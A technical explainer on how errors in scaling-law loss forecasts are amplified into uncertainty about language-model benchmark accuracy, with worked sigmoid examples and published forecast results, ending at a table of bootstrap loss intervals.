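# How small errors in a loss forecast become large uncertainty about benchmark accuracy

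## What links a loss forecast to a benchmark score?

A language model assigns probabilities to the next token in a text, where a token is usually a word or part of a word. In pretraining, developers run the model over a very large amount of text and adjust its internal numbers, called parameters, so that it gives more probability to the tokens that actually come next. They track this process with a number called the loss, but people who choose between models mostly look at accuracy on benchmarks, which are fixed sets of test questions with known answers.

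A large training run costs too much to repeat, so developers try to forecast its outcome before it ends, and often before it begins. They usually predict the final loss from smaller models, then use a fitted curve to convert that loss to a benchmark accuracy. Where the curve is steep, a small error in the predicted loss becomes a large error in the predicted accuracy.

### Loss, perplexity and bits-per-byte

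The loss is the average negative natural logarithm of the probability the model gave to each token that actually came next in held-out text (text kept out of training). Suppose the text is "The cat sat", in three tokens, and the model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.25 and 0.1. The negative logarithms are 0.69, 1.39 and 2.30, so the loss is their average, 1.46 nats per token (a nat is the unit for natural logarithms). A lower loss is better, and a model that gave every correct token a probability of 1 would have a loss of zero.

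Perplexity is the exponential of the loss. Here it is about 4.3, the value a model would get by spreading its probability evenly over 4.3 tokens at every step.

Loss per token has an awkward dependence on the tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens. If another tokenizer cut "The cat sat" into six tokens and the total stayed at 4.38 nats, the loss would halve to 0.73 although the text as a whole would be no more probable. Bits-per-byte removes most of this problem by dividing by the length of the text instead. The total of 4.38 nats is 6.32 bits (divide by ln 2, about 0.693), and the phrase is 11 bytes long, which gives 0.57 bits per byte. In general:

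bits-per-byte = loss in nats per token / (ln 2 × average bytes per token)

The difference between the scales can be large. *Parameter Golf* (2026), a study of a contest to build very small models, describes a vocabulary of 1,024 tokens that averages about 2.4 bytes per token and one of 8,192 tokens that averages about 3.7. The contest's baseline score of 1.2244 bits per byte converts to 2.04 nats per token with the smaller vocabulary and 3.14 with the larger.

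Bits-per-byte depends slightly on the tokenizer, although many papers call it independent. *Tokenizer Myths and Where To Find Them* (2026) points out that untrained models with different tokenizers get different scores on it. For example, take a model that has learned nothing and spreads its probability evenly over all tokens. With the 1,024-token vocabulary above, its loss is 10 bits per token, or about 4.2 bits per byte. With the 8,192-token vocabulary, its loss is 13 bits per token, or about 3.5 bits per byte.

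### Task loss and accuracy

Loss on general text may be a poor predictor of accuracy on a particular benchmark, so some forecasters measure loss on the benchmark itself. *Establishing Task Scaling Laws via Compute-Efficient Model Ladders* (Bhagia, Liu and colleagues, 2024) defines task loss as the negative log-likelihood of the correct answer divided by the answer's length in bytes. One of its examples comes from HellaSwag, a test of everyday reasoning in which the model must pick the most likely continuation of a short scene. In the scene, a woman is outside with a bucket and a dog that is trying to avoid a bath. The correct continuation is that she "gets the dog wet, then it runs away again," and only the tokens of that continuation count towards the task loss. If "The cat" were the question and " sat" the correct answer, with a negative log-likelihood of 3.32 bits, the task loss would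 be 3.32 bits divided by 4 bytes, or 0.83 bits per byte.

Accuracy is the share of questions a model gets right. A rise in accuracy from 40% to 44% is a rise of 4 percentage points and a relative rise of 10%. Papers on forecasting report errors both ways, but this report states differences in accuracy in percentage points.

The link between loss and benchmark score also depends on how evaluators determine the model's answer. In the ranked-classification format, they compute the loss of each candidate answer separately and take the lowest as the model's choice. In the multiple-choice format, they list all the options in the prompt and take the letter to which the model gives the highest probability. Bhagia and colleagues forecast accuracy in the ranked-classification format, because models show no skill at the multiple-choice format until they have several billion parameters.

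### Why developers predict loss first

The main practical reason to forecast loss first is that gains in accuracy can appear only in larger models. A developer who wants to extrapolate from small models needs them to show a trend, but on a hard benchmark their accuracy may stay at chance (25% with four options) whatever their size.

Loss keeps changing in that region. Suppose a question has four answers of equal length, and one wrong answer holds a probability of 0.25 throughout. As a series of models improves, the probability of the correct answer rises from 0.02 to 0.05 to 0.20, and the loss on it falls from 3.91 to 3.00 to 1.61 nats. The score is zero at all three probabilities, but it is one at 0.30 because the correct answer is then more probable than the wrong one. Averaging over many questions smooths the jumps, but accuracy still depends on how much probability the wrong answers hold,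 which the loss on the correct answer doesn't measure. *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?* (2024) identifies this dependence as the mechanism that makes multiple-choice scores hard to predict.

According to OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023), loss also usually fluctuates less than other measures from small training runs to large ones, which is why the developers chose it.

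### The scaling law for loss

Loss falls with scale in a regular enough way that a short formula describes it. The standard version comes from Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, who trained over 400 models at DeepMind and fitted their final losses with

L(N,D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Here L is the loss at the end of training, N is the number of parameters and D is the number of training tokens. The other five symbols are constants that the researchers fit to the data:

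- E is the irreducible loss. It corresponds to the entropy of natural text, the unpredictability that would remain for an ideal model.
- A and α (alpha) set how much loss comes from the model's limited size, and how fast that part shrinks as N grows.
- B and β (beta) do the same for the limited amount of training.

The terms A/N^α and B/D^β make up the reducible loss, the only part that more scale can remove. Hoffmann and colleagues obtained E = 1.69, A = 406.4, B = 410.7, α = 0.34 and β = 0.28. For their model Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion training tokens, these constants give a loss of 1.69 + 0.083 + 0.163, or about 1.94 nats per token, of which only about 0.25 is reducible.

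The constants depend on the data and the tokenizer as much as on the method. *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* (2023) refitted the same formula for C4, a public collection of web text, and got an E of about 1.87 and a value of 0.353 for both exponents. So a developer using a new data mixture has to refit the constants instead of reusing published ones.

Some forecasters use training compute as the only input. Compute, written C, is the number of arithmetic operations in the run (FLOPs), roughly 6 × N × D. OpenAI's version was L(C) = aC^b + c, where b is negative and c is the irreducible part. The form with N and D is still the most widely used, according to Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026) in *Small-Scale Experiments*. However, *Predicting Large Model Test Losses with a Noisy Quadratic System* (2026) reports that this form's predictions get worse as the compute gap between the fitted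 models and the predicted one widens.

### The curve from loss to accuracy

Converting loss to accuracy only makes sense if models with the same loss have about the same accuracy. There is decent evidence that they do. In *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025) cite several groups who found that models with equal pretraining loss tend to perform alike even when their sizes and training lengths differ, but warn that the relationship is "far from absolute". The conversion also requires the pretraining data to stay the same.

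Given that, one can plot each model as a point, with loss on the horizontal axis and accuracy on the vertical, and draw a curve through the points. The usual choice is a sigmoid, an S-shaped curve:

Acc(L) = c + (a − c)/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

Suppose such a plot shows an invented four-option benchmark, with loss increasing to the right. The curve is flat at 25% on the far right, where models are weak. This is the floor, c, which here equals chance. The curve levels off at the ceiling, a, which is 95%, on the far left. The midpoint, L0, is the loss at which accuracy is halfway between the floor and the ceiling, in this case 2.0 nats, where accuracy is 60%. The steepness, k, determines how quickly accuracy changes with loss. About three quarters of the rise in accuracy happens within a band of loss 4/k wide, centred on the midpoint. If accuracy rises from 33% to 87% as loss falls from 2.2 to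 1.8 nats, the band is 0.4 nats wide and k is 10 per nat.

Bhagia and colleagues use the same curve with different labels. Their b is the floor, their a is the distance from floor to ceiling, and their k is negative. They justify the shape by noting that weak models answer at random and that strong models' accuracy approaches the 100% limit.

The table below combines the invented benchmark with the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues to show how differently loss and accuracy behave. Each row has 20 training tokens per parameter.

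| Parameters | Training tokens | Reducible loss | Total loss | Accuracy (approx.) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 million | 2 billion | 1.80 | 3.49 | 25% |
| 1 billion | 20 billion | 0.89 | 2.58 | 25% |
| 10 billion | 200 billion | 0.44 | 2.13 | 40% |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.25 | 1.94 | 70% |

Loss falls by 0.91 nats between the two smallest models with no visible change in accuracy, but it falls by only 0.19 nats between the two largest, where accuracy rises by 30 percentage points. A developer with only the two smallest models could fit a trend in loss but could not locate the midpoint.

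Gadre, Smyrnis and colleagues (2024) used an exponential instead of a sigmoid in *Language models scale reliably with over-training and on downstream tasks*. They fitted Err(L) = ε − k·exp(−γL), where Err is top-1 error (one minus accuracy), L is loss, and k is a scale factor, not the steepness above. The error levels off at ε for weak models and falls faster as loss declines, but the curve does not flatten again as accuracy rises. They applied it to the average over 17 tasks and noted that individual tasks can be difficult to predict.

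### A two-step forecast in order

The work begins with a model ladder, a series of models of increasing size that share one training recipe, in which the smaller models are used to predict the larger ones. Bhagia and colleagues built a ladder to forecast two models of the open OLMo 2 family, one with 7 billion parameters trained on 4 trillion tokens and the other with 13 billion parameters trained on 5 trillion. They used four sizes, from 190 million to 1.3 billion parameters, and trained each size for four different lengths, from 20 to 200 tokens per parameter. The resulting 16 models had the same architecture and data mixture as the targets, and training them took less than 1% of the targets' combined compute. The targets were trained on several hundred tokens per parameter, so the forecast had to extrapolate in relative training length as well as in size.

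Next, the researchers fitted a loss curve for each benchmark. They averaged the task loss over the last five checkpoints of every ladder model (a checkpoint is a copy of the model saved during training) and chose the five constants of L(N,D) to fit the 16 results. They assumed that a formula for general text would also work for task loss, then checked how well it fitted.

Intermediate checkpoints provide the extra points needed to fit the loss-to-accuracy curve. Bhagia and colleagues used about 1,400 pairs of loss and accuracy per benchmark, after discarding the first tenth of each run and smoothing the rest with a moving average. They also added one artificial point, an accuracy of 100% at a loss of zero, partly because the ladder models are too small to do well on some tasks. For those tasks, the upper part of the curve depends largely on that point and on the curve's assumed shape.

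To predict the target model's benchmark accuracy, one puts its N and D into the loss formula, then puts the resulting loss into the sigmoid. This calculation does not account for how reliable the predicted loss is, so any error in the loss carries over into the predicted accuracy.

The predicted loss can also come from extending the trend in a run's own early checkpoints, instead of from a ladder. *Forecasting Downstream Performance of LLMs With Proxy Metrics* (2026) extrapolates accuracy in this way, using the training trajectory of the 7-billion-parameter OLMo 3 model to forecast its score on ARC Challenge, a set of grade-school science questions. Developers normally lower the learning rate, the size of each adjustment to the parameters, on a schedule that ends with the run. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the loss partway through a long schedule is higher than the loss of a model whose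 schedule had ended at that point. Mid-run losses therefore do not belong on a curve fitted to finished models without a correction.

### Where the procedure came from

Early attempts predicted benchmark performance directly from parameters, data or compute, and the relationship was often noisy. OpenAI's March 2023 report on GPT-4 included a well-known loss forecast but did not link loss to accuracy. Shortly after the training run started, OpenAI predicted the model's final loss on the company's internal code from models trained with at most a ten-thousandth of the compute, without using partial results from the run. It also forecast how often GPT-4 would solve problems from HumanEval, a set of Python programming tasks, but made that forecast directly from compute.

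In March 2024, Gadre and colleagues described how to predict benchmark error from compute and training length by combining two fits, one of loss as a function of compute and training length, and one of error as a function of loss. They tested the method on 104 models they had trained, ranging from 11 million to 6.9 billion parameters.

Meta used a similar method for a frontier model a few months later. *The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (2024) explains that existing scaling laws typically predicted only next-token loss, while Meta wanted to predict how its 405-billion-parameter flagship would do on benchmarks. Its engineers related the loss on correct answers to training compute, using runs of up to 10^22 FLOPs. They then fitted a sigmoid from that loss to accuracy, adding data from the older Llama 2 models, which had a different data mixture and tokenizer but reached higher accuracy. Training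 the flagship took 3.8 × 10^25 FLOPs, about 3,800 times as many as the largest of the small runs. The published example covers only one benchmark, ARC Challenge. In December 2024, Bhagia and colleagues published separate forecasts for eight benchmarks.

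## How does a few percent of loss error become tens of points of accuracy?

The effect of a loss error on the accuracy forecast depends on the slope of the loss-to-accuracy curve at the predicted loss. Where the curve is flat, a forecaster can misjudge the loss by several percent and still be nearly right about the accuracy.

### The slope of the curve

Take the sigmoid with floor c, ceiling a, midpoint L0 and steepness k, and write p for the fraction of the way from floor to ceiling:

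p = 1/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))

Acc(L) = c + (a − c)·p

The derivative of p with respect to L is −k·exp(k(L − L0))/(1 + exp(k(L − L0)))². Since exp(k(L − L0))/(1 + exp(k(L − L0))) equals 1 − p, this simplifies to −k·p(1 − p). Multiplying by the distance from floor to ceiling gives the slope of the accuracy curve:

slope = −(a − c)·k·p(1 − p)

The minus sign only means that accuracy falls as loss rises, so the rest of the derivation uses the size of the slope. The term p(1 − p) has its maximum of 0.25 at the midpoint, p = 0.5. It drops to 0.09 at p = 0.1 or 0.9, and to 0.0475 at p = 0.05 or 0.95.

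An error of 1% in the loss is 0.01 × L nats. Multiplying that by the slope, and by 100 to get percentage points, gives the amplification factor, the number of points of accuracy error for each 1% of loss error:

amplification factor = (a − c)·k·L·p(1 − p)

At the midpoint, this factor is (a − c)·k·L0/4. It has no units, because k is per nat and L is in nats. Converting both to bits per byte leaves it unchanged, so one can use it to compare curves whose losses are in different units.

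### A worked example

An illustrative benchmark has L0 = 2.0 nats, k = 20 per nat, a floor of 0 and a ceiling of 100%. A floor of 0 suits tasks where the model writes out its answer and guessing almost never works. The amplification factor at the midpoint is 20 × 2.0/4 = 10, so each 1% of loss error moves accuracy by about 10 percentage points.

Suppose the forecaster predicts a loss of 2.0 nats, and therefore an accuracy of 50%. If the true loss is 1% higher, at 2.02 nats, then k(L − L0) is 0.4 and the accuracy is 1/(1 + exp(0.4)), or 40%. If the true loss is 1% lower, the accuracy is 60%. The table gives the range of true accuracy for four sizes of loss error, for this benchmark and two variations on it.

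| Loss error | Midpoint, exact | Midpoint, linear rule | Midpoint, floor of 25% | p = 0.05, floor of 0 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ±0.2% | 48–52% | 48–52% | 61–64% | 4.6–5.4% |
| ±1% | 40–60% | 40–60% | 55–70% | 3.3–7.5% |
| ±3% | 23–77% | 20–80% | 42–83% | 1.4–16% |
| ±5% | 12–88% | 0–100% | 34–91% | 0.6–31% |

The linear rule (loss error times amplification factor) is accurate for loss errors up to about 1%. For larger errors, it overstates the accuracy range at the midpoint because it uses the steepest slope throughout, while the curve flattens on both sides. At ±5%, the rule gives a range of 0 to 100%, but the true range is 76 points wide.

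Raising the floor to 25%, as on a four-option test, shrinks the gap between the floor and the ceiling by a quarter. The predicted accuracy at the midpoint becomes 62.5%, and the factor falls from 10 to 7.5. A ±3% loss error still leaves a range of about 40 points in accuracy.

The last column puts the forecast near the bottom of the curve, at a loss of 2.15 nats and a predicted accuracy of 5%. The amplification factor there is only 2.0, so a ±1% error in the loss has a barely noticeable effect on accuracy. At a higher loss, where the predicted accuracy is 0.1%, even a ±5% loss error leaves the true accuracy at about 1% or below. A developer who tests a forecasting method on models this weak will find that it works very well, but will learn almost nothing about how well it would work where the curve is steep.

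The linear rule also fails differently near the floor, where it underestimates how much accuracy can rise. At p = 0.05, it predicts that a 5% error in loss adds about 10 points, for an accuracy of 15%, but the true accuracy can reach 31% because the curve steepens as loss falls. A forecast that accuracy will still be near zero can therefore be far too low, but it can't be far too high.

### How steep are fitted curves?

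An amplification factor of 10 is high compared with those from the published curves for multiple-choice tests. Bhagia and colleagues published the fitted constants for their eight benchmarks, using curves that take task loss in bits per byte as input. Applying the formula above to these constants gives the amplification factor at each curve's midpoint.

| Benchmark | Floor to ceiling | k | Midpoint | Factor at midpoint |
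|---|---|---|---|---|
| HellaSwag | 26–99% | 12.74 | 0.77 | 1.79 |
| Social IQa | 40–100% | 7.16 | 0.89 | 0.96 |
| OpenBookQA | 21–100% | 4.31 | 1.08 | 0.92 |
| ARC-Challenge | 22–100% | 5.91 | 0.71 | 0.82 |
| PIQA | 54–100% | 5.03 | 0.96 | 0.56 |
| MMLU | 26–100% | 4.83 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| CommonsenseQA | 14–100% | 2.21 | 1.13 | 0.54 |
| ARC-Easy | 35–100% | 4.13 | 0.74 | 0.50 |

On HellaSwag, the steepest of them, a ±3% error in task loss at the midpoint moves accuracy by about 5 points either way. On MMLU, a broad test of academic and professional knowledge, it moves accuracy by less than 2 points.

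The factor depends on which loss is used. Bhagia and colleagues also tried a cross-entropy over all the answer options, which takes the wrong answers into account. Their predictions of this loss for the target models were off by 4–5% on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, and they report that accuracy was far more sensitive to it than to the loss on the correct answer. The resulting forecasts of MMLU accuracy were off by about 9 points for the 7-billion-parameter model and 10 for the 13-billion-parameter one. If the loss error caused the whole error in accuracy, the factor was around 2, about four times the value in the table.

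These eight curves don't support treating tens of points of accuracy as the normal result of a 3% loss error. An effect that large requires a benchmark where accuracy climbs much more steeply, as with k = 20.

### When is the accuracy undetermined?

So far the loss error has been a fixed bound, but a real forecast has a distribution of possible errors. Accuracy is undetermined, in an exact sense, when that distribution makes every value between the floor and the ceiling equally likely. The forecast then adds nothing to knowing the floor and the ceiling.

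This happens exactly when the forecast is at the midpoint and its error follows a logistic distribution with scale 1/k. The logistic distribution is a bell curve with slightly heavier tails than the normal distribution. Its cumulative distribution, the probability of a value below z, is 1/(1 + exp(−z)) when the scale is 1.

The fraction p is uniformly distributed because the accuracy curve has the same S-shape as the cumulative distribution of the error. The scaled error z = k(L − L0) follows a logistic distribution with scale 1, and p is below some value x whenever z is above ln((1 − x)/x). The probability of that is 1/(1 + (1 − x)/x), which equals x. So p has a 10% chance of being below 0.1, a 50% chance of being below 0.5, and so on, as in any uniform distribution between 0 and 1.

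The standard deviation of this distribution is π/(√3·k), or about 1.81/k. In the worked example that is 0.091 nats, which is 4.5% of the loss. Smaller errors leave some information:

- With a standard deviation of 4.5% of the loss, there is an 80% chance that the accuracy lies between 10% and 90%.
- With half that error, 2.3%, the 80% range is 25–75%.
- With a quarter of it, 1.1%, the 80% range is 37–63%.

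By the same formula, accuracy would become undetermined only if the standard deviation reached 18% of the task loss for HellaSwag and 73% for CommonsenseQA.

The uncertainty in accuracy depends on the predicted accuracy as well as the size of the error. If the forecaster predicts an accuracy of 5% on the illustrative benchmark, an error with scale 1/k gives an 80% range of 0.6–32%. That range is still wide, but it excludes most possible accuracies.

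Forecasters more often assume a normal error, which gives a similar but not exactly uniform distribution of accuracy. With the forecast at the midpoint, this distribution has a single peak at the centre as long as k times the standard deviation is below √2. Above that value it splits into two peaks, because more of the possible losses lie on the flat parts of the curve, where a wide band of losses maps to nearly the same accuracy. In the example, the split occurs at a standard deviation of 0.071 nats, or 3.5% of the loss. At 5%, the peaks are near 2% and 98%. Accuracy is then about 1.5 times as likely to be close to 10% as close to 50%, so a forecast of "50%, give or take" gives the average of the possible outcomes but not a likely one.

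### Why a few percent is a lot

A 3% error is large in a loss forecast, though it would be excellent in most other kinds of forecasting. Most of the loss is irreducible, so 3% of the total is a much larger percentage of the part that scale can reduce.

In this example, the irreducible loss E is 1.7 nats and the reducible loss is proportional to compute to the power −0.15. Both are round numbers close to what the constants from Hoffmann and colleagues imply. Their E was 1.69, and their exponents of 0.34 and 0.28 give (0.34 × 0.28)/(0.34 + 0.28), or 0.154, when a developer splits compute optimally between model size and data.

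At a loss of 2.0 nats, only 0.30 nats are reducible, so a 3% error in the loss, or 0.06 nats, is a fifth of the reducible part. Lowering the reducible loss from 0.30 to 0.24 would take (0.30/0.24)^(1/0.15), or 4.4, times the compute. A model with a reducible loss of 0.36 has had 3.4 times less compute than one at 0.30, and 15 times less than one at 0.24. A 3% error in the loss is therefore equivalent to an error in the training compute of a factor of 3.4 to 4.4. A 1% error is equivalent to a factor of about 1.5 to 1.6, and a 5% error to a factor of 6.8 to 15.

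The same conversion shows that accuracy climbs slowly with compute, even though it changes steeply with loss. On the illustrative benchmark, accuracy rises from 10% to 90% as the loss falls from 2.11 to 1.89 nats, a change of 11%. Under the assumed law, this takes about 170 times as much compute. On a plot with a logarithmic compute axis, the rise would look gradual, spanning more than two powers of ten.

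Accuracy on real benchmarks can rise about as steeply as the illustrative curve. *Hinted Scaling Laws* (van Adrichem, Bailey et al., 2026) evaluated a series of open models called Delphi on GSM8K, a set of grade-school maths problems. Every model trained with less than 10^22 FLOPs scored between 0.5% and 2%, but the one trained with 10^23 scored 25.9%. On the illustrative curve, going from 2% to 26% takes roughly a tenfold increase in compute. The comparison is rough because it rests on a few points at the bottom of the curve, but it suggests that k = 20 is not absurd for tasks with written answers.

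How much compute a loss error is equivalent to depends heavily on E, the irreducible loss, which nobody can observe directly. The closer a model's loss is to E, the more compute each percent represents. With the exponent still at 0.15, lowering E to 1.6 reduces the compute factor for a 3% error to between 2.5 and 3.0, and raising E to 1.8 increases it to between 5.7 and 11.

*Tokens-per-Parameter Coverage Is Critical for Robust LLM Scaling Law Extrapolation* (Kricheli, Reid and colleagues, 2026) shows that a ladder with one fixed ratio of tokens to parameters makes the loss formula ill-conditioned, meaning that very different constants fit the data almost equally well. This happens because model size (N) and data (D) rise together and their exponents are nearly equal, so the fit cannot separate their effects. A conversion from such a ladder may still hold for models with the same ratio, but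 it is risky for a model trained much longer relative to its size.

The formula also assumes plenty of fresh text. *Practical Scaling Laws* (Bryant and Liu, 2026) points out that researchers calibrated it on runs that pass over their data once, and that it does not distinguish between the total number of examples seen and the number of unique examples. If a developer has to repeat data, extra compute may reduce the loss by less than the formula predicts.

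### Percent of which loss?

Papers can report loss error as a percentage of either the total loss or the reducible loss, so the same 3% can describe errors of very different sizes. In the worked example, 3% of the total loss is 0.06 nats, which leaves the accuracy anywhere from 23% to 77%. An error of 3% of the reducible loss is 0.009 nats, or 0.45% of the total, and leaves the accuracy between 45% and 55%. Multiplying a percentage of the total loss by L/(L − E), which is 6.7 here, converts it to a percentage of the reducible loss.

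Task loss needs separate treatment because its irreducible part differs between benchmarks. Bhagia and colleagues fitted values of 0.00 bits per byte for CommonsenseQA, 0.45 for MMLU and 1.20 for OpenBookQA. For their 13-billion-parameter model, inverting the sigmoids at the predicted accuracies gives predicted task losses of about 0.76 on MMLU and 1.27 on OpenBookQA. A 1% error in total task loss is therefore a 1% error in the reducible part on CommonsenseQA, about 2.5% on MMLU and about 17% on OpenBookQA.

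Percentage errors for different benchmarks, or for task loss and general loss, are therefore not directly comparable. Multiplying each error by the amplification factor of its own curve converts them all to percentage points of accuracy. Accuracy is usually treated as having no counterpart to irreducible loss. Krajewski, Shidani and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting the Scaling Properties of Downstream Metrics in Large Language Model Training*, reason that a model with unlimited compute could in principle answer every question correctly, though mislabelled and ambiguous questions may prevent this in practice.

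### The other sources of error

The loss forecast is only one input to the predicted accuracy. The forecaster also has to estimate the curve, and the score that the finished model gets includes some luck. For small errors, the contributions from the loss and the three main constants of the curve add up as follows, where δ marks the error in each quantity:

accuracy error ≈ −(a − c)·p(1 − p)·[k·(δL − δL0) + (L − L0)·δk] + p·δa

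The midpoint of the climb, L0, enters the formula in the same way as the loss, but with the opposite sign. A 1% error in L0 is therefore as harmful as a 1% error in the loss, and a perfect loss forecast doesn't remove it. If L0 and the loss are both wrong by the same amount in the same direction, for example because the evaluation text is slightly harder than the forecaster believed, the errors cancel.

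An error in k has no effect at the midpoint, where L − L0 is zero. Its effect is largest at about p = 0.18 and p = 0.82, where a 10% error in k shifts the accuracy by 2.2 points if the curve runs from 0 to 100%. An error in the ceiling shifts the accuracy in proportion to p, so the shift is negligible for weak models and almost as large as the error itself for strong ones.

A benchmark's finite number of questions adds sampling error. If a model's true accuracy is q and the benchmark has n questions, the standard error of the model's score is √(q(1 − q)/n). At 50% accuracy, this is 2.2 points on OpenBookQA (500 questions), 1.5 points on ARC-Challenge (1,172) and 0.4 points on MMLU (14,042). Some of this error cancels if the ladder and the target answer the same questions and the forecaster only wants to predict the score on those questions.

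The next table applies these formulas to the illustrative benchmark at three points on the curve. The error sizes in the left column are assumptions.

| Source of error | p = 0.05 | Midpoint | p = 0.95 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Loss, 1% | 2.0 points | 10 points | 1.8 points |
| Midpoint L0, 1% | 1.9 points | 10 points | 1.9 points |
| Steepness k, 10% | 1.4 points | 0 points | 1.4 points |
| Ceiling, 5 points | 0.3 points | 2.5 points | 4.8 points |
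| 500 test questions (standard error) | 1.0 points | 2.2 points | 1.0 points |

Independent errors combine as the square root of the sum of their squares, so the largest one dominates. A 10-point error and a 2.2-point sampling error together make about 10.2 points, so doubling the number of questions would barely reduce the total. Near the middle of a steep curve, only a better loss forecast or a better estimate of L0 helps much.

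When the loss forecast is very good, sampling error can matter as much as the forecast error, or more. The model card of Marin's *delphi-3e20-6.7Bparams-7Btokens*, one of the Delphi models, reports that the project predicted the final loss of its largest run to within 0.2%. Even if each 1% of loss error becomes 10 points of accuracy, a 0.2% error becomes only 2 points, about the same as the sampling error with 500 questions. On a flatter curve such as OpenBookQA's, the sampling error is equivalent to an error of about 2.4% in the task loss.

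### When the curve is the weak point

The published results for ARC-Challenge allow a check on this arithmetic. Bhagia and colleagues predicted an accuracy of 52.7% for the 13-billion-parameter model, which scored 63.8%. Even with the model's true task loss, their curve gave an accuracy 3.5 points too low (a relative error of 5.5%). The other 7.6 points came from a predicted loss that was 9.4% too high, so each percent of loss error accounted for about 0.81 points of accuracy. The same calculation gives 0.81 for the 7-billion-parameter model, and the constants of the fitted curve imply 0.82.

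The two errors shifted the forecast in the same direction on ARC-Challenge, but they nearly cancelled on Social IQa, a test of reasoning about social situations. For the 7-billion-parameter model, the predicted loss was 4.3% too high, which lowered the forecast by about 4 points, but the curve was also too high, which raised it by about 3. The final forecast therefore missed by only 1.2 points. A small final error in a two-step forecast is weak evidence that either step was accurate.

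Krajewski and colleagues argue that this compounding is a reason to drop the loss and fit accuracy directly to compute. This removes one source of error, and the developer knows the compute of a planned run almost exactly. But the forecaster still has to estimate the compute at which accuracy climbs, so all of the uncertainty about the climb's position is now in the constants of the new curve.

The worst case is a ladder whose models all score at the floor, because almost any midpoint and steepness would fit their scores. Van Adrichem and colleagues fitted a sigmoid to the scores of the two smallest Qwen2.5 models on AIME, a set of competition maths problems, using parameter count as the input. The curve predicted close to 100% for the 32-billion-parameter model, which scored 12%. The fit didn't use a loss forecast, so the whole error of about 88 points came from the curve.

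Even when a ladder's models score above chance, they may not determine the upper half of the accuracy curve. On OpenBookQA, the loss law of Bhagia and colleagues levels off at 1.20 bits per byte, but the midpoint of their sigmoid is at 1.08. Together, the fits imply that no model in this family could reach the midpoint, and that accuracy would level off at about 50% however large the model. This limit more likely comes from errors in the fits than from the benchmark itself.

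Because the models in its own ladder score near the floor, Marin fits the sigmoid to models from outside the ladder. These models show the loss at which accuracy climbs, but using them assumes that other developers' models reach the same accuracy as Marin's at the same loss on the benchmark. Any systematic difference between the two groups acts as an error in L0.

### Noise between runs and checkpoints

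Two runs with the same settings but different seeds give different results, because the seed is the number that determines a model's random starting parameters and usually the order of its training data. This seed noise affects both the target model's score and the ladder points from which the forecaster extrapolates.

The second effect can be larger. Van Adrichem and colleagues forecast GSM8K accuracy for the largest Delphi model with a method that gives small models partial help so that they score above zero. The average error over nine choices of training models was 3.3 points with several seeds at each compute budget and 10.2 points with one. The largest model had only one seed, so the amount of noise in its own score is unknown.

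Scores also fluctuate within a run. Bhagia and colleagues measured the standard deviation of accuracy over the last ten checkpoints of their largest ladder model and found 0.1 points on MMLU, about 1 point on OpenBookQA and 1.9 points on BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions. Across ten benchmarks, those with noisier task loss also had larger errors in predicting the 7-billion-parameter model's accuracy from loss (correlation 0.82). Ten benchmarks is a small sample, and one of them, Winogrande, had both the noisiest loss and by far the largest error, so it may account for much of the correlation. Measuring the noise takes little compute, however, and a forecaster can do it before the target run begins.

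## How far off are loss forecasts in practice?

The best-documented forecasts of large runs missed the loss on general text by 0.2% to 1.7%. Those runs used roughly 240 to 1,100 times the compute of the largest model in the fit. Beforehand, a forecaster could have justified only a wider uncertainty of several percent in each direction. A developer deciding about a run knows only that uncertainty, because the error can't be measured until the run is over.

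### Forecasts and finished runs

The smallest error, within 0.2%, was for the largest Delphi model. Marin, an open project, trained the Delphi models at compute budgets from 3 × 10^18 to 10^23 FLOPs. It preregistered the forecast for the largest run, fixing the number before anyone could know the result. The forecast took 300 times less compute than the run. That model had 25 billion parameters and, according to Marin's *About Delphi*, was trained on 628 billion tokens, about 25 per parameter.

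Delphi's design probably helped. At each compute budget, the ladder contains models of several sizes, with the larger ones trained on fewer tokens. One has 6.7 billion parameters but was trained on only 7 billion tokens. The ratio of tokens to parameters therefore varies across the ladder, which avoids the single fixed ratio that Kricheli and colleagues warn about. All the models also share one recipe, in which a formula sets the learning rate for each training length, so the target differs from the ladder mainly in scale.

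With the round numbers from the earlier compute example, a 0.2% loss error is equivalent to about 9% of the training compute. A forecast that close is very accurate, but a single success is weak evidence of how accurate the method usually is. If its errors were normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1%, about one forecast in six would still be within 0.2% of the actual loss, and with a standard deviation of 2%, about one in twelve would.

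Merrill, Li and colleagues (2026) provide three more cases in *Olmo Hybrid*. They fitted one law to transformers, the usual architecture for language models, and another to hybrids that replace most of the transformer's attention layers with recurrent ones. For each law, they used models of seven sizes, from 60 million to 1 billion parameters, and five training lengths, from 10 to 160 tokens per parameter. They then compared the laws' predictions with the losses of three much larger models.

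The two models with 7 billion parameters, one of each architecture, ended within 0.28% of the predicted loss. The third, a transformer with 32 billion parameters, ended at a loss of 2.02 nats, while the fitted law predicted 2.05, an error of 1.69%. Under the law's constants, that error is equivalent to roughly a factor of two in compute.

The same transformer law gave a forecast that was slightly too low for the 7-billion-parameter model and one that was clearly too high for the larger model, so a forecaster could not have used the first error to correct the second forecast. These tests were also weaker than Delphi's, because the two transformers belong to the earlier Olmo 3 family and their losses already existed when the researchers fitted the law. The large runs also used a different learning-rate schedule from the ladder, which if anything makes the small errors more impressive.

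### How wide are the intervals?

Merrill and colleagues also estimated the uncertainty of their forecasts with a bootstrap. They refitted the law 1,000 times, each time to 35 points drawn at random from the 35 in the ladder, with repeats allowed, and took the range that held the middle 95% of the predictions. The table gives the results for the transformer, assuming the best split of compute between model size and data. The largest run in the ladder used about 10^21 FLOPs.

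| Compute (FLOPs) | Predicted loss | 95% interval | Relative to the prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10^19 | 3.12 | 3.10–3.14 | −0.6% to +0.6% |
| 10^20 | 2.78 | 2.75–2.79 | −1.1% to +0.4% |
| 10^21 | 2.51 | 2.45–2.55 | −2.4% to +1.6% |
| 10^22 | 2.31 | 2.21–2.36 | −4.3% to +2.2% |
| 10^23 | 2.15 | 2.00–2.23 | −7.0% to +3.7% |

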